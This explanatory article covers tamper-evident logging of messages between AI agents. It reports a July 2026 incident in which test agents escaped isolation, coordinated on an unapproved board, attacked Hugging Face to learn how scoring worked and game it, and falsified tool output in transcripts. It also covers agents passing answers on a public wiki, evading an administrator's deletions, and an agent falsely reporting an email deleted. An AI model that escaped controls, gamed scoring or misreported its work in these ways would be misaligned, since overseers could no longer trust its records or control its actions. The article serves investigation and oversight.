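# Tamper-evident logging of messages between AI agents for investigating incidents

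## What a tamper-evident log can and cannot show

A tamper-evident log is a record that lets anyone who checks it detect later changes. Security researchers had designed such logs for computer forensics by the late 1990s. Companies now run AI agents in teams, and when a team does something wrong, the messages between its agents may be the only record of why. The same logging technique can be used for those messages.

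A tamper-evident log can show that an entry has not changed since its writer finished it, but not that the writer recorded everything or that the entries were correct to begin with.

### Agents, harnesses and messages

An agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps, calling software tools and, in a team, exchanging messages with other agents. One kind is the coding agent, which *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) describes as a language-model system that reads files, writes and runs code, and uses command-line tools.

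A model only produces output, and a separate program, the harness, turns that output into action. In *From Prompt to Harness* (2026), a guide to building a harness from scratch, the model proposes an action, and the harness determines whether to run it and selects what goes into the history of the run. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also has the harness route messages between agents and log every step. So the program that runs an agent usually also writes the agent's log.

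A transcript is the record of one agent's run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines it as the complete record of one attempt at a task, including outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. Engineers intend transcripts to be complete, but real ones sometimes aren't. The operator is the organisation that runs the agents and, in most cases, holds the log.

Suppose a company uses three agents to buy supplies: a planner, a researcher and a buyer. An employee asks the planner for 40 air filters. The planner asks the researcher to find a supplier, and the researcher replies that part F-210 costs $38 and comes in boxes of ten. The planner then instructs the buyer to order 40 of F-210 at $38. The buyer enters 40 in the supplier's order form, where the unit is a box. The company receives 400 filters and a bill for $1,520, when it needed only four boxes for $152.

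An investigator cannot explain this order from the buyer's transcript alone, because the buyer followed the instruction it received. The box size was in the researcher's reply but missing from the planner's instruction, and an investigator needs both messages to see that.

An inter-agent message is any content that one agent sends or leaves and another agent reads, whether or not the operator approved the channel. If the researcher had also saved its findings, including the box size, in a shared file, and the buyer had opened that file before ordering, the file would count as an inter-agent message. It would also change the explanation, because the buyer would have had the right information and still ordered the wrong quantity. The definition has to be this broad because agents do not always keep to the channels they are given. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another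 set up their own message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

### A log for a reader who was absent

Most operators already keep logs, usually for debugging. A debugging log is for a developer who knows the program, trusts it, and can often run it again. Live monitoring is for a person or program watching for a bad action in time to stop it. An incident log is for someone who reads it days or months later, saw none of the events, and may suspect whoever wrote it. For example, a supplier who refuses to take back 360 surplus filters has no reason to accept the company's word for what its agents told each other.

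*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls this requirement auditability: authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during the run and afterwards. Where several agents work together, it makes the operator of the orchestration layer, the software that assigns work to them, responsible for keeping their audit trails coherent. For the filter order, that operator is the company. The three transcripts must fit into one sequence of events so that the investigator can tell which message the buyer had seen when it ordered.

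*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan et al., 2026) lists what an auditor has to establish: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. According to the paper, observability tools, the tracing and dashboard software developers use for debugging, don't address the last two. Context is also easy to lose. In one of the paper's examples, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the second version. A log that holds only the successful send makes this look routine, when the rewrite may have been a way around the policy. An investigator therefore needs the blocked attempt in the log, even though a developer fixing a crash may prefer to leave it out.

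Logging is still needed even with a good monitor. Nian and colleagues point out that investigators still need an explanation for any blocked action and a trace of any allowed one. A monitor would probably have allowed the filter order, since 40 items at $38 do come to $1,520 and nothing about the total looks odd.

### Hashes and signatures

Careful reading is a poor way to detect alterations, so a reader who distrusts a record needs another check. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) took 115 records of agent runs and made a copy of each with one alteration. Twenty human annotators read the originals and the copies, with three people reading each one. By majority vote, they recognised 37% of the altered copies and wrongly flagged 10% of the originals.

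A hash, or digest, is a short value that a program computes from data of any length. The standard US algorithms in the National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary* produce digests of between 160 and 512 bits. The same data always gives the same digest, but changing "40" to "400" in a long log gives a different one. With a sound algorithm, nobody has a practical way to write a second text that matches the first one's digest. Someone who kept the digest of Monday's log can therefore compute it again on Friday and compare the two to check whether the log has changed.

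Anyone can compute a hash, so a person who edits an entry can also replace the digest stored next to it. Comparing an entry with its digest can therefore be relied on to reveal an edit only if the editor could not change the reader's copy of the digest.

Digital signatures close part of this gap. The signer keeps one key private and publishes a matching public key. Signing software computes a signature from the entry's hash and the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this text. Changing an entry without invalidating its signature requires the private key, so an operator that holds both the log and the key can still alter entries, or cut some out and sign what remains. Hash chains and Merkle trees extend the protection to the whole log, so that removing or reordering entries can also be detected.

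"Tamper-evident" is a weaker claim than "tamper-proof". *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) defines tamper-evident audit trails as records engineered to make later modification, deletion or gaps detectable. Nobody could change a tamper-proof log at all. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, examine the common claim that an operator's logs are "complete and tamper-proof" and conclude that no evidence an auditor could collect would establish that the logs are tamper-proof.

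If someone wipes a tamper-evident log, the deletion is obvious, but investigators still can't read the lost entries. Hashes don't address that loss, so the log also needs backup copies and access controls. The checks detect tampering only when someone runs them. The "gaps" in the definition are places where entries were removed, and the checks can't reveal an event that was never recorded.

### Integrity, completeness and truthfulness

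Integrity means that the entries have not changed since they were written. Completeness means that no entries are missing. Truthfulness means that the entries match what happened. People often speak of "a log you can trust" without distinguishing these properties, and most of the disappointment with sealed logs comes from this confusion.

Suppose the company produces a log of the filter order with four entries: the employee's request for 40 filters, the planner's question to the researcher, the planner's instruction to the buyer, and a result, "order placed, 40 filters". Every hash matches and every signature is valid, so the log has integrity. But it is incomplete, because the researcher's reply about boxes of ten is missing, and untruthful, because the supplier's system holds an order for 400. An investigator who assumed that valid signatures guaranteed the contents would conclude that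 the supplier shipped the wrong quantity.

Zhao and colleagues work through a similar case, constructed for teaching. A firm's document agent has a signed, hash-chained log that passes verification and shows three external emails with attachments. The firm's mail gateway, which every external email has to pass through, shows four from the agent's account. Verifying the log again will not show whether the agent sent the fourth by a path that the log does not cover, the log dropped an entry, or a person used the same account.

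A log can therefore disprove a claim that an agent always complied, but it cannot prove one on its own. For example, suppose the claim is that the buyer orders only what the planner has instructed it to order. If the log of instructions is complete, one genuine order with no matching instruction disproves the claim. However many orders do match, the claim remains unproven because the buyer may have placed another order that was not logged. Zhao and colleagues prove the general version under a model in which the audited party can omit actions from its own records but does not invent any. In that model, no signature or hash chain over those records can establish that every action complied. Establishing that requires evidence from another source, such as the gateway's list, that would show any action the party left out.

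A record can be incomplete even when no one is trying to deceive. Dai and colleagues ran an unmodified copy of SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness that accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with one company's model, the record was missing tool calls, either for this reason or because a call had an argument the harness would not accept. Nothing in those records was false, and they read as orderly accounts. Of the 365 unaltered records in the study, the researchers found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent. A reader with only the record could not tell whether it was one of the 33.

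Much of what a log holds is agents' statements, which may be false. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that ends its run with "Your flight has been booked", but the booking exists only if it is in the airline's database. The Decoder's *An OpenClaw AI agent asked to delete a confidential email* describes a test in which researchers pressed an agent named Ash to delete a message. Ash lacked the tool to do so, so it reset its local email program instead and reported the problem solved, although the message was still in the mailbox on the server.

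If the agent Ash says it solved a problem by deleting an email but did not delete it, the log entry "Ash reported the problem solved" is accurate, while "email deleted" is false. Both entries may come from the same sentence of Ash's output, so the log's designer has to record separately what an agent stated, what a tool returned, and what an outside system confirmed.

Dai and colleagues also tested directly whether a seal makes a record true. They added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, another coding harness, and then made the harness write false entries as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in 14 more it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, as it should, because nobody had changed the entries after the harness wrote them.

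### Who might falsify the record

Zhao and colleagues want the writer of each record named because trust in the record depends on who wrote it and who could change it. In a team of agents, four parties could do either, and the useful test of any safeguard is which of them it stops.

| Possible falsifier | What it can typically reach | What is usually beyond its reach |
|---|---|---|
| Outside attacker | Whatever a stolen password or a software flaw opens, often including stored log files | Copies on systems the attacker has not entered |
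| Agent | Its own messages, and the files and commands available where it runs | The harness and its storage, if the isolation holds |
| Harness | Every entry as it writes it, and every tool result before the model receives it | Records that other systems keep, such as the supplier's orders |
| Operator | The harness, the storage, the signing keys and the deletion settings | Copies in the hands of other organisations |

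An outside attacker can sometimes make a log misleading without altering it. In the same tests that The Decoder describes, someone changed their display name to impersonate another person. Ash noticed the impersonation in the existing channel, where the fixed user ID did not match, but accepted the false identity once the attacker opened a new private channel. A log that kept only display names would attribute the attacker's instructions to the wrong person, even though every hash would be valid.

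Agents can put false statements into a record by making them, as Ash did. Some have also altered the record itself. METR found altered passages in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated from the July 2026 incident, though all the alterations it saw were small. How much of the record an agent can access depends on where the operator puts the recorder, the component that writes the log entries. If the transcript is in a folder that the agent's own commands can edit, the agent and harness rows of the table are nearly the same.

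Of the four, the harness can most easily falsify a record unnoticed, because it acts before there is a record to seal. It need not be malicious; SWE-agent's missing calls came from an ordinary design choice. The harness can also mislead the agent. In another experiment, Dai and colleagues inserted code that changed a failing test result to a passing one before it reached the model or the record. An agent given that result reports success, and its transcript supports the false report. The researchers also examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness. The best three kept append-only logs, but the harness wrote those too.

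The operator chooses and configures the harness, so it can do everything the harness can. It also holds the keys, so it can alter the log afterwards, and it has the most to lose if the record is embarrassing. In the dispute over the filters, the company could drop the researcher's reply from its log, sign the shorter version and hand it over. To detect this, the supplier would need evidence from outside the company, such as a digest of the original log that the company had deposited elsewhere before the dispute began.

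## What investigators recovered, and what they lacked, in two 2026 incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws, and OpenAI had meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another. They got past both barriers through a service that the test machines shared. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

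Those counts come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had not intended the board to exist, so nobody had kept a log of it for investigators to use. They had to work from what other systems happened to have saved, and they reported in detail where those records fell short. In a separate case that summer, agents left thousands of posts on a public wiki, and the gaps in the evidence were almost the reverse.

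### Two partial records

The first record was a copy of the board, a storage area where agents had posted within an internal service that supplied software packages. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. The copy held about 20 million entries. METR could pick out about 1.2 million posts by agents because they began with the same two letters. More than a million were fragments of files, because a post could hold only a short text and agents had to cut each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces. METR identified 5,855 files and decoded 4,489. The other 1,366 were incomplete or corrupted. About 63,000 further entries were messages in words.

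The second record was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning.

A board entry has a text and a time, but its author chose the name on it, and any agent could post under any name. On 13 July one agent admitted on the board that it had accidentally impersonated another and triggered an action nobody wanted. Some agents then started signing their messages, and by the end of that day 19 of them had published keys and signed 429 messages. The signatures tied later messages to whoever had first claimed a name, but nothing tied the name to a particular run. METR was not confident that a name usually belonged to a single agent until it had nearly all the transcripts and could find the action behind almost any message.

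The board also doesn't show who read a message. METR had to check the readers' transcripts to find out, and this changed its understanding of who was in charge. Of 30 agents it chose at random, nine had at some point received assignments that came from a single coordinating agent, often through other agents. Neither the sender's transcript nor the receiver's would have been enough alone to establish that chain.

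### Tracing messages back to their writers

METR first worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had collected by searching for signs of the steps in the intrusion. To find out how much this set covered, METR drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for their writers. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and METR found the writers of only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then tried to trace about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and succeeded with 25% of them. It estimated that the set, from which investigators had drawn their conclusions until then, contained roughly 30% of the agent activity.

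OpenAI then used a simpler rule to select a second set, supplying all 1,196 ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July that contained the board's address. Some were already in the first set, so the combined total was about 1,300.

METR tested the enlarged set in the same way. It drew 100 messages from those dates, leaving out file fragments, and searched every transcript for the action that had written each one. It found the action for 93. For six more it found an agent that had probably written the message, or a script that had probably sent it, but not the moment of writing. One message had no identifiable author. (METR's itemised breakdown has seven cases in the middle group and so adds up to 101, a slip that hardly affects the result.)

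The test works because posts were recorded separately in two places, with the text on the board and the act of posting in the agent's transcript. If the transcripts show the posting of 93 out of 100 randomly chosen messages, they probably show it for about 93% of all messages on the board. METR concluded that the agents in its set produced well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts had captured a bit over 90% of it.

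Both figures are uncertain because they come from a sample of 100. By the standard binomial calculation, 93 in 100 is compatible with a true share of about 86% to 97%, and 99 in 100 with a share above about 94.5%. "Well over 95%" is therefore a slightly stronger claim than the sample alone supports, though still a reasonable best guess.

The percentages also cover only messages that were on the board when OpenAI copied it, not messages that agents sent elsewhere or that someone deleted before then. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board would probably be missing from the transcripts too, and the test would not reveal its absence.

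### Missing times and missing stretches

The transcripts recorded roughly when each agent started and stopped, but not when it took individual actions. OpenAI told METR that it could not restore the missing timestamps with the time and computing power available, so METR estimated them. Agents sometimes learned the real time as they worked, for instance by running a command that prints the date. METR used these moments as fixed points and spaced the steps between them evenly.

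Suppose an agent sees that it is 10:00 and, 30 steps later, that it is 10:30. The method assigns one minute to each step, so it puts the end of the tenth step at 10:10. If the third step was a program that ran for 20 minutes and the other 29 steps split the remaining 10 minutes equally, the tenth step actually ended at about 10:23.

METR measured such errors by hiding known times one by one and estimating each from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 trials, the median error was about 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the largest error was about nine hours. But fixed points tend to cluster, so these trials mostly covered the stretches where estimating is easy. METR therefore also asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions, ten at fixed points and ten in between. The fixed points were right to within a few seconds and the estimates to within a few minutes.

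METR's estimated times are good enough to chart a four-day incident hour by hour, but not always to establish which agent influenced another. METR found at least three agents that seemed to have falsified a tool call before the agent whose technique the others adopted, but it could not rule out that its estimates had put them in the wrong order. OpenAI retrieved exact times for the 20 actions, so at least some of the missing times existed in another record.

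Some of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. Each agent worked in a container, a self-contained software environment that sometimes reset. A reset wiped the recent part of the agent's transcript and returned its memory to an earlier state, but the agent's posts stayed on the board. Two of the 100 sampled messages came from these lost periods. One agent had written both, and its later reasoning mentioned finding messages of its own that it did not remember sending. Using a separate method, METR estimated that resets had erased the record of 3–4% of what these agents did after they discovered the board, which is consistent with the tracing result.

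Other transcripts were cut short. In three of the sampled cases, the message appeared on the board after its writer's transcript had ended, in one case about three and a half hours after. METR does not know how many transcripts are incomplete in this way, or why a large fraction of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, all stopped at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. Because the agents had not discussed any shared deadline, METR thinks an outside process probably killed them. METR would know why they stopped if the system that launched them had logged a single line giving the time and reason for each shutdown.

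### Other channels and a late copy

The agents had started another board about five hours before the main one, in a different part of the package service, and they found several other places there to leave messages. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unapproved communication that went through the service. METR had the same impression but did not check the figure carefully.

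The estimate does not cover what agents exchanged outside the service, for example by leaving files on an external site or in Hugging Face datasets. METR searched its transcripts for such exchanges and judged them to be a small minority of the relevant communication. It could not count them because no one had a list of everything the agents had sent out.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents had been leaving each other notes in the package service since May. In early July the agents used the service so heavily that it crashed, and OpenAI found that some of them had gained administrator access. OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the service on 6 July. According to METR, OpenAI said the switch erased all the messages on the earlier board, but according to OpenAI's report, responders preserved the old system's storage. These accounts can both be true if the messages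 disappeared from the running service but survived in the stored copy. METR saw only one transcript from before the switch, so its account of how the agents learned to communicate starts late.

The date of the copy matters more. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents again obtained administrator credentials on 13 July, this time for the new service, and other agents regained that access on 19 July. OpenAI made the copy on 20 July, so for a week some agents may have been able to edit or delete posts on the board that investigators later used to reconstruct their behaviour.

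METR looked for signs of this. In the transcripts it had, agents sometimes tried to edit or delete messages, but METR saw none succeed and could think of little reason for them to do so. It considers a significant alteration unlikely. However, its transcripts cover almost nothing after 13 July, when the access would have been most useful. If OpenAI had stored a digest of the board elsewhere on 12 July, investigators could have checked every message up to that date against it, even if the board was changed afterwards.

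### Two statements about falsified tool calls

METR found altered passages in about 7% of its transcripts (at least 96). These were falsified tool calls, in which some or all of the output did not come from the command shown above it. Every case METR found was an obvious test. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because METR relied on AI to search the transcripts and later noticed cases the search had missed.

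OpenAI's report describes the same kind of behaviour but states that none of the attempts OpenAI observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". This appears at first to contradict METR's report, which says that agents altered output in the transcripts.

OpenAI and METR may be describing different logs. OpenAI gave METR a set of transcripts, but its own monitors might read a record made at another point, where the real output was still present. If so, OpenAI has a better record than the one the investigators received. METR, however, supposed that a model grading these runs would have used transcripts like the ones METR was reading. It also understood that OpenAI's version of ExploitGym used no such grader. OpenAI's statement about graders may therefore be true only because no grader read any transcript, so its statement about monitors matters more.

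Alternatively, "affected" may refer only to changes made after an entry was written. METR found no successful case of that either, though agents often tried. On this reading, the log has integrity at that point but isn't truthful, because it accurately records a false output.

An investigator could determine which explanation is right by comparing the falsified calls in a few of the 96 transcripts with the monitors' log of the same calls and with a record, made beyond the agents' reach, of the commands the machine actually ran. If the monitors' log contains the real output, the first explanation is correct. If it contains the false output, OpenAI's statement holds only for later edits. METR could not make this comparison because it did not see OpenAI's report before publication and checking that report was outside its remit.

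This gives little reason to doubt METR's main findings. If agents had falsified their records extensively without leaving a trace, METR would have expected to find some cases between that and the obvious tests in scale, and it found none. A single disputed tool call is harder to trust, because nothing in the transcript guarantees that its output is real.

### The attack as Hugging Face could see it

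Hugging Face investigated with records of what the attackers did, but without the message board. On 16 July, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported more than 17,000 recorded events and said the company did not know which model was behind them.

OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their incidents by matching traces. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with a third party. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after its own breach. It had also found the network name of OpenAI's package service and the same third-party account. Until the companies compared their evidence, neither could tell that it came from the same incident.

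Hugging Face published a full reconstruction of the intrusion at the end of July, titled *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (listed in Willison, 2026). *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes its summary at length. The company recovered records of about 17,600 actions, in about 6,280 groups, that the agents took between the early hours of 9 July and the afternoon of 13 July. Most of the evidence came from a computing environment that belonged to neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face, which the agents had taken over and used as a base. While working to stop the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the logs the agents had left there. It matched these against its own platform's logs and decrypted most of the hidden commands.

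The reconstruction depended on a lucky but incomplete find. The figure of 17,600 covers only the actions that Hugging Face could recover, so the true total could be much higher. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily counts ranging from 1,130 on 13 July to 7,677 on 11 July, the day the agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's machines. Some of that variation might reflect which logs survived. skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* reproduces a passage in which Hugging Face says that most of the actions led nowhere and that the successful route was buried among thousands of failures.

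Hugging Face's account is detailed on what happened on its systems but weaker on who took part and why. The summary refers throughout to "the agent", while METR counted about 700 agents. Someone observing only the server can't easily tell one attacker with many machines from hundreds of agents that divide up the work on a board elsewhere.

The two accounts also differ on the motive. Hugging Face inferred that the agent wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR, which had the agents' messages and reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test would be scored so that they could fool the scoring. It looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that this was the main motive for about 60% of them, while about 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' runs. An AI model assigned those labels and METR did not check them closely, so the percentages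 are uncertain. An agent that downloads a private dataset about the test leaves the same trace on Hugging Face's servers whichever motive it has, so investigators could tell the two motives apart only from the messages and reasoning.

### Agents on a public wiki

Reuters reported that outside researchers discovered the second incident in late August while searching the web for unauthorised agent activity. Their report, collusion.wiki, counts about 18,000 posts by agents that described themselves as OpenAI's. Most of the posts were on DSE wiki, a German-language site for programmers that had seen only 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents were doing a timed task that involved looking up facts online. They were supposed to be able to read the web but not write to it, but they used the wiki to pass answers to one another, making around 13,000 edits in the seven days after 16 June. OpenAI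 has acknowledged the activity on the wiki and says it was unrelated to Hugging Face. The researchers also believe a different group of agents was responsible.

These investigators could read the messages without permission because the wiki's edit history was public. An administrator had been deleting the agents' pages in alphabetical order, and one agent noticed and made a backup page whose name began with ZZZ so that it would last longer. The edit history was the investigators' main safeguard against these deletions, and they rebuilt most of the deleted pages from it.

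How much investigators could rebuild depended on the wikis' minimum length for saving edits, which nobody had chosen with investigations in mind. DSE wiki saves every edit of more than 64 characters, and another wiki that the agents used saves every edit of more than 100. As a result, a few deleted pages cannot be recovered. The loss may be small, but it is not random, because the limits put short posts at risk, and a post as short as "R3: 41.7%" could carry an answer from one agent to the next.

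The researchers had no transcripts, so they could not read the agents' reasoning or instructions, or determine whether the task was part of training or testing. They also had to work out whose agents these were. The agents had posted under more than 3,700 different made-up names. Of about 17,000 edits on DSE wiki, 98.5% came from addresses belonging to Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI uses. Within minutes of an edit, there was usually a visit to the same page from an address associated with ChatGPT's page-reading tool. This was strong circumstantial evidence that the agents were OpenAI's, and OpenAI later acknowledged that they were.

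Volunteers have traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), but much of it remains unverified. They can read the posts, but in most cases have not been able to tell which company was running the agents.

### The gaps and the records that would have closed them

Most of the missing records are ordinary ones that some system could have written at the time. Falsified output is harder to handle because it requires a recorder that the agents cannot access.

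| Gap | What it left uncertain | Record that would have closed it |
|---|---|---|
| No times on individual actions | The order of events a few minutes apart | A clock time on every action, written as it happens |
| Activity lost in container resets | About 3–4% of what the agents did after finding the board | A copy of each entry sent out of the container at once |
| Transcripts that end early | What agents did afterwards, and why so many stopped together on 12 July | The time and reason for every shutdown, from the system that launches the agents |
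| Names that agents chose themselves | Who wrote a message, unless the writer's transcript survives | A run identifier that the operator's systems attach to every post |
| Messages on other channels | How much communication bypassed the main board | A list of everything each agent sent out or wrote to a shared service |
| Shared files that METR could not decode | The contents of 1,366 files | A copy of each whole file, with its digest |
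| Board copied after agents had administrator access | Whether anyone edited or deleted posts before 20 July | Regular digests of the board, stored where the agents had no access |
| Falsified tool output | Whether a given output in a transcript is real | A record of the commands that actually ran, made outside the agents' reach |
| Partly recovered logs at Hugging Face | The total number of actions, and at first whose agents they were | OpenAI's own complete log of its agents' outgoing traffic |
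| Short edits that the wikis did not save | The contents of a few deleted pages | An edit history with no minimum length, or the operator's copy of each post |
| No transcripts for the wiki posts | The agents' instructions and reasoning | The operator's transcripts, matched to the posts |

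## Choosing what to record about each message

Several gaps in the July 2026 investigation each resulted from one missing field, such as the time of an action or the identifier of a run. Operators usually can't fill in a missing field after an incident, so they have to choose which fields to record before the agents start work.

Nian and colleagues prove that a missing field can make it impossible to tell from a log whether a policy was followed. Take a policy that a program could check, such as "orders above $1,000 need a person's approval". If no entry has a field for approvals, the log can't show whether the $1,520 filter order complied, however many other events it holds. The policy is then undecidable, which is different from violated. An operator should therefore list the questions and policies first and work out the fields from them.

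### Sender, content, time and channel

The sender field should identify the run. The operator's own systems should assign the identifier, not the agents, which assigned the identifiers on the July message board. A permanent name such as "buyer" is not specific enough, because a company may run five copies of the buyer at once on different orders. Permanent names do help in finding every run of the same agent, so a good entry has both the name and the run identifier.

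The recipient field records whoever the sender addressed. If a post on a board or a note in a shared file has no addressee, the entry should name the board or file and list who had access to it.

The recorded content is the full text of the message and any attachments. A summary of the researcher's reply might read "found F-210 at $38", which leaves out the detail that explains the wrong order. Some operators store a hash instead of the text to protect personal data, but a hash can only confirm that a copy kept elsewhere matches the original.

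Each message often needs more than one timestamp. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), a proposed format for records of agents' actions, distinguishes when an action finished, when the recorder captured it and when an outside custodian accepted the record. A long delay between the first two means somebody had time to change the entry before it reached the log.

An investigator can use the channel to decide where to look for other copies of a message and other agents that read it. If the planner sent its instruction directly, probably only the buyer saw it, but if the planner wrote it in a shared file, any agent with access to the file might have acted on it.

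### What the reader's model received

An AI model reads a message when the text is part of the input to a particular model call, which may not happen even if the message was delivered. Between delivery and that call, the harness may shorten a long message, replace older messages with a summary, or drop them. If the planner's harness had cut off the researcher's reply after the price, the planner would never have seen the box size, although the log would record the full reply as delivered.

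The log also needs an entry for when the receiving agent reads the message. This entry should identify the agent's run and the model call, and give the time and the message text as it appeared in the model's input. An investigator will need the rest of that input too, including the agent's instructions, earlier messages and tool results. Most of this repeats from one call to the next, so the recorder can store each piece once and keep an ordered list of the pieces' hashes for each call.

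A complete copy of the input shows only what the model had available, and the model may have overlooked some of it.

### Actions, versions and authority

An entry for a tool call should include the tool's name, the full arguments and the raw result. Calls that the harness refused should have entries too. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that lists a database query but omits its arguments and the data it returned, so nobody can reconstruct the action.

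The log should identify the versions of the model, the agent's standing instructions and its tool descriptions, because operators often change models and prompts, sometimes between an incident and its investigation. In the filter case, the description of the order form could show whether the buyer should have asked how many filters a box held. If it read "quantity, in boxes", the buyer knew the unit and should have asked, but if it read only "quantity", the buyer had no reason to.

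Authority is harder to record because it passes from one party to the next. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Unless the records connect the request, the delegations and the purchase, the user can't tell which of the three agents was at fault or whom to ask for a refund.

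Kühlewind and Birkholz also point out that an agent's authority can change during a run, for example when a person approves one purchase or an agent hands part of its task to another. Each entry should therefore record the authority that applied at the time of the message and who granted it, rather than rely on a list of permissions from the start of the run.

### Whether to keep the model's reasoning

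Many models write out reasoning before they act, and it can reveal a motive that actions don't, as it did in the July incident. In the filter case, the reasoning might show whether the planner overlooked the box size or believed the order form counted single filters. The company would fix those two mistakes differently. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) quotes payment card industry guidance that logs should be good enough to audit the reasoning process "where possible".

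The main argument against relying on an agent's visible reasoning is that it may differ from the reasoning that actually produced the agent's actions, as Birkholz and colleagues warn in the August revision of their format. Visible reasoning can also repeat confidential material from the agent's input, and some model providers release it only in encrypted form, so the operator needs the provider's help to read what it has stored.

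On balance, operators should keep an agent's reasoning where they can get it, because they can delete the text later but can't recreate it. They should store it in separate entries, with tighter access than the messages. Investigators should treat the reasoning as a statement by the agent, a lead to check against the tool calls.

### Why clock time does not settle the order

Investigators often need to know whether an agent acted before or after it learned something. Timestamps alone can't reliably show this, because clocks on different machines disagree. Suppose the clock on the buyer's machine is three seconds slow. The planner sends its instruction at 09:14:07 and the buyer places the order two seconds later, but the buyer's machine records the time as 09:14:06. The timestamps then put the purchase one second before the instruction.

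Better synchronisation shrinks this error, but an earlier time still does not show that the information arrived. Suppose the researcher saves the box size in a shared file at 09:14:05. The file is older than the order, but the buyer may never have opened it. Exact times would have helped METR rule out some agents as the source of the July falsification technique, but would not have shown who had learned it from whom.

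In 1978 the computer scientist Leslie Lamport defined an order that does not depend on clocks. An event A "happened before" an event B if at least one of these holds:

- The same agent did both, and did A first.
- A is the sending of a message and B is the reading of it.
- A chain of such steps leads from A to B.

If neither A nor B happened before the other, they are concurrent. Neither could have influenced the other through any recorded message, even if the clocks show that one came first.

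### Lamport clocks, vector clocks and stored hashes

A Lamport clock is a counter that each agent keeps. The agent adds one for every event and attaches the current value to each message it sends. When an agent reads a message, it sets its counter to one more than the larger of its own value and the attached value. If event A happened before event B, A always has the lower number, but a lower number doesn't prove that A happened before B.

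A vector clock tracks which events happened before others by giving each agent a list of counters, one for every agent in the team. An agent adds one to its own counter for every event and attaches the whole list to each message it sends. The receiving agent compares that list with its own, keeps the larger value in each position, and then adds one to its own counter. Event A happened before event B exactly when no number in A's list is larger than the matching number in B's and at least one is smaller.

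The clocks in the filter order, with the shared file added, are as follows. Each vector lists the planner's counter, then the researcher's, then the buyer's.

| Event | Lamport clock | Vector clock |
|---|---|---|
| Planner asks the researcher for a supplier | 1 | (1, 0, 0) |
| Researcher reads the question | 2 | (1, 1, 0) |
| Researcher replies with the box size | 3 | (1, 2, 0) |
| Researcher saves the box size in a shared file | 4 | (1, 3, 0) |
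| Planner reads the reply | 4 | (2, 2, 0) |
| Planner instructs the buyer | 5 | (3, 2, 0) |
| Buyer reads the instruction | 6 | (3, 2, 1) |
| Buyer places the order | 7 | (3, 2, 2) |

The vectors rule out that the buyer had seen the shared file when it placed the order. The file's vector has a 3 for the researcher and the order's has only a 2, so nothing the researcher did after its reply had reached the buyer. The Lamport numbers alone, 4 for the file and 7 for the order, could suggest that the buyer had seen the file.

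Vector clocks add a lot of data in large teams. The July board had about 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages, counting each whole file as one message. At 8 bytes per counter, a full vector takes 9,600 bytes, so attaching one to every message adds about 672 MB. That is manageable, and software can reduce it by sending only the counters that have changed. But the total grows with the number of agents multiplied by the number of messages, so ten times as many of both would add about 67 GB.

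The alternative is to list, in each message's entry, the hashes of the messages its writer had read, which are called the entry's parents. Hashes are commonly 32 bytes long, so three parents take 96 bytes per message, or about 7 MB for the whole board. An agent that reads many messages before writing needs a longer list, but the list would need 300 parents to take as much space as the vector. The recorder can keep lists short by including only the messages the agent has read since its previous message and linking to that message for the rest.

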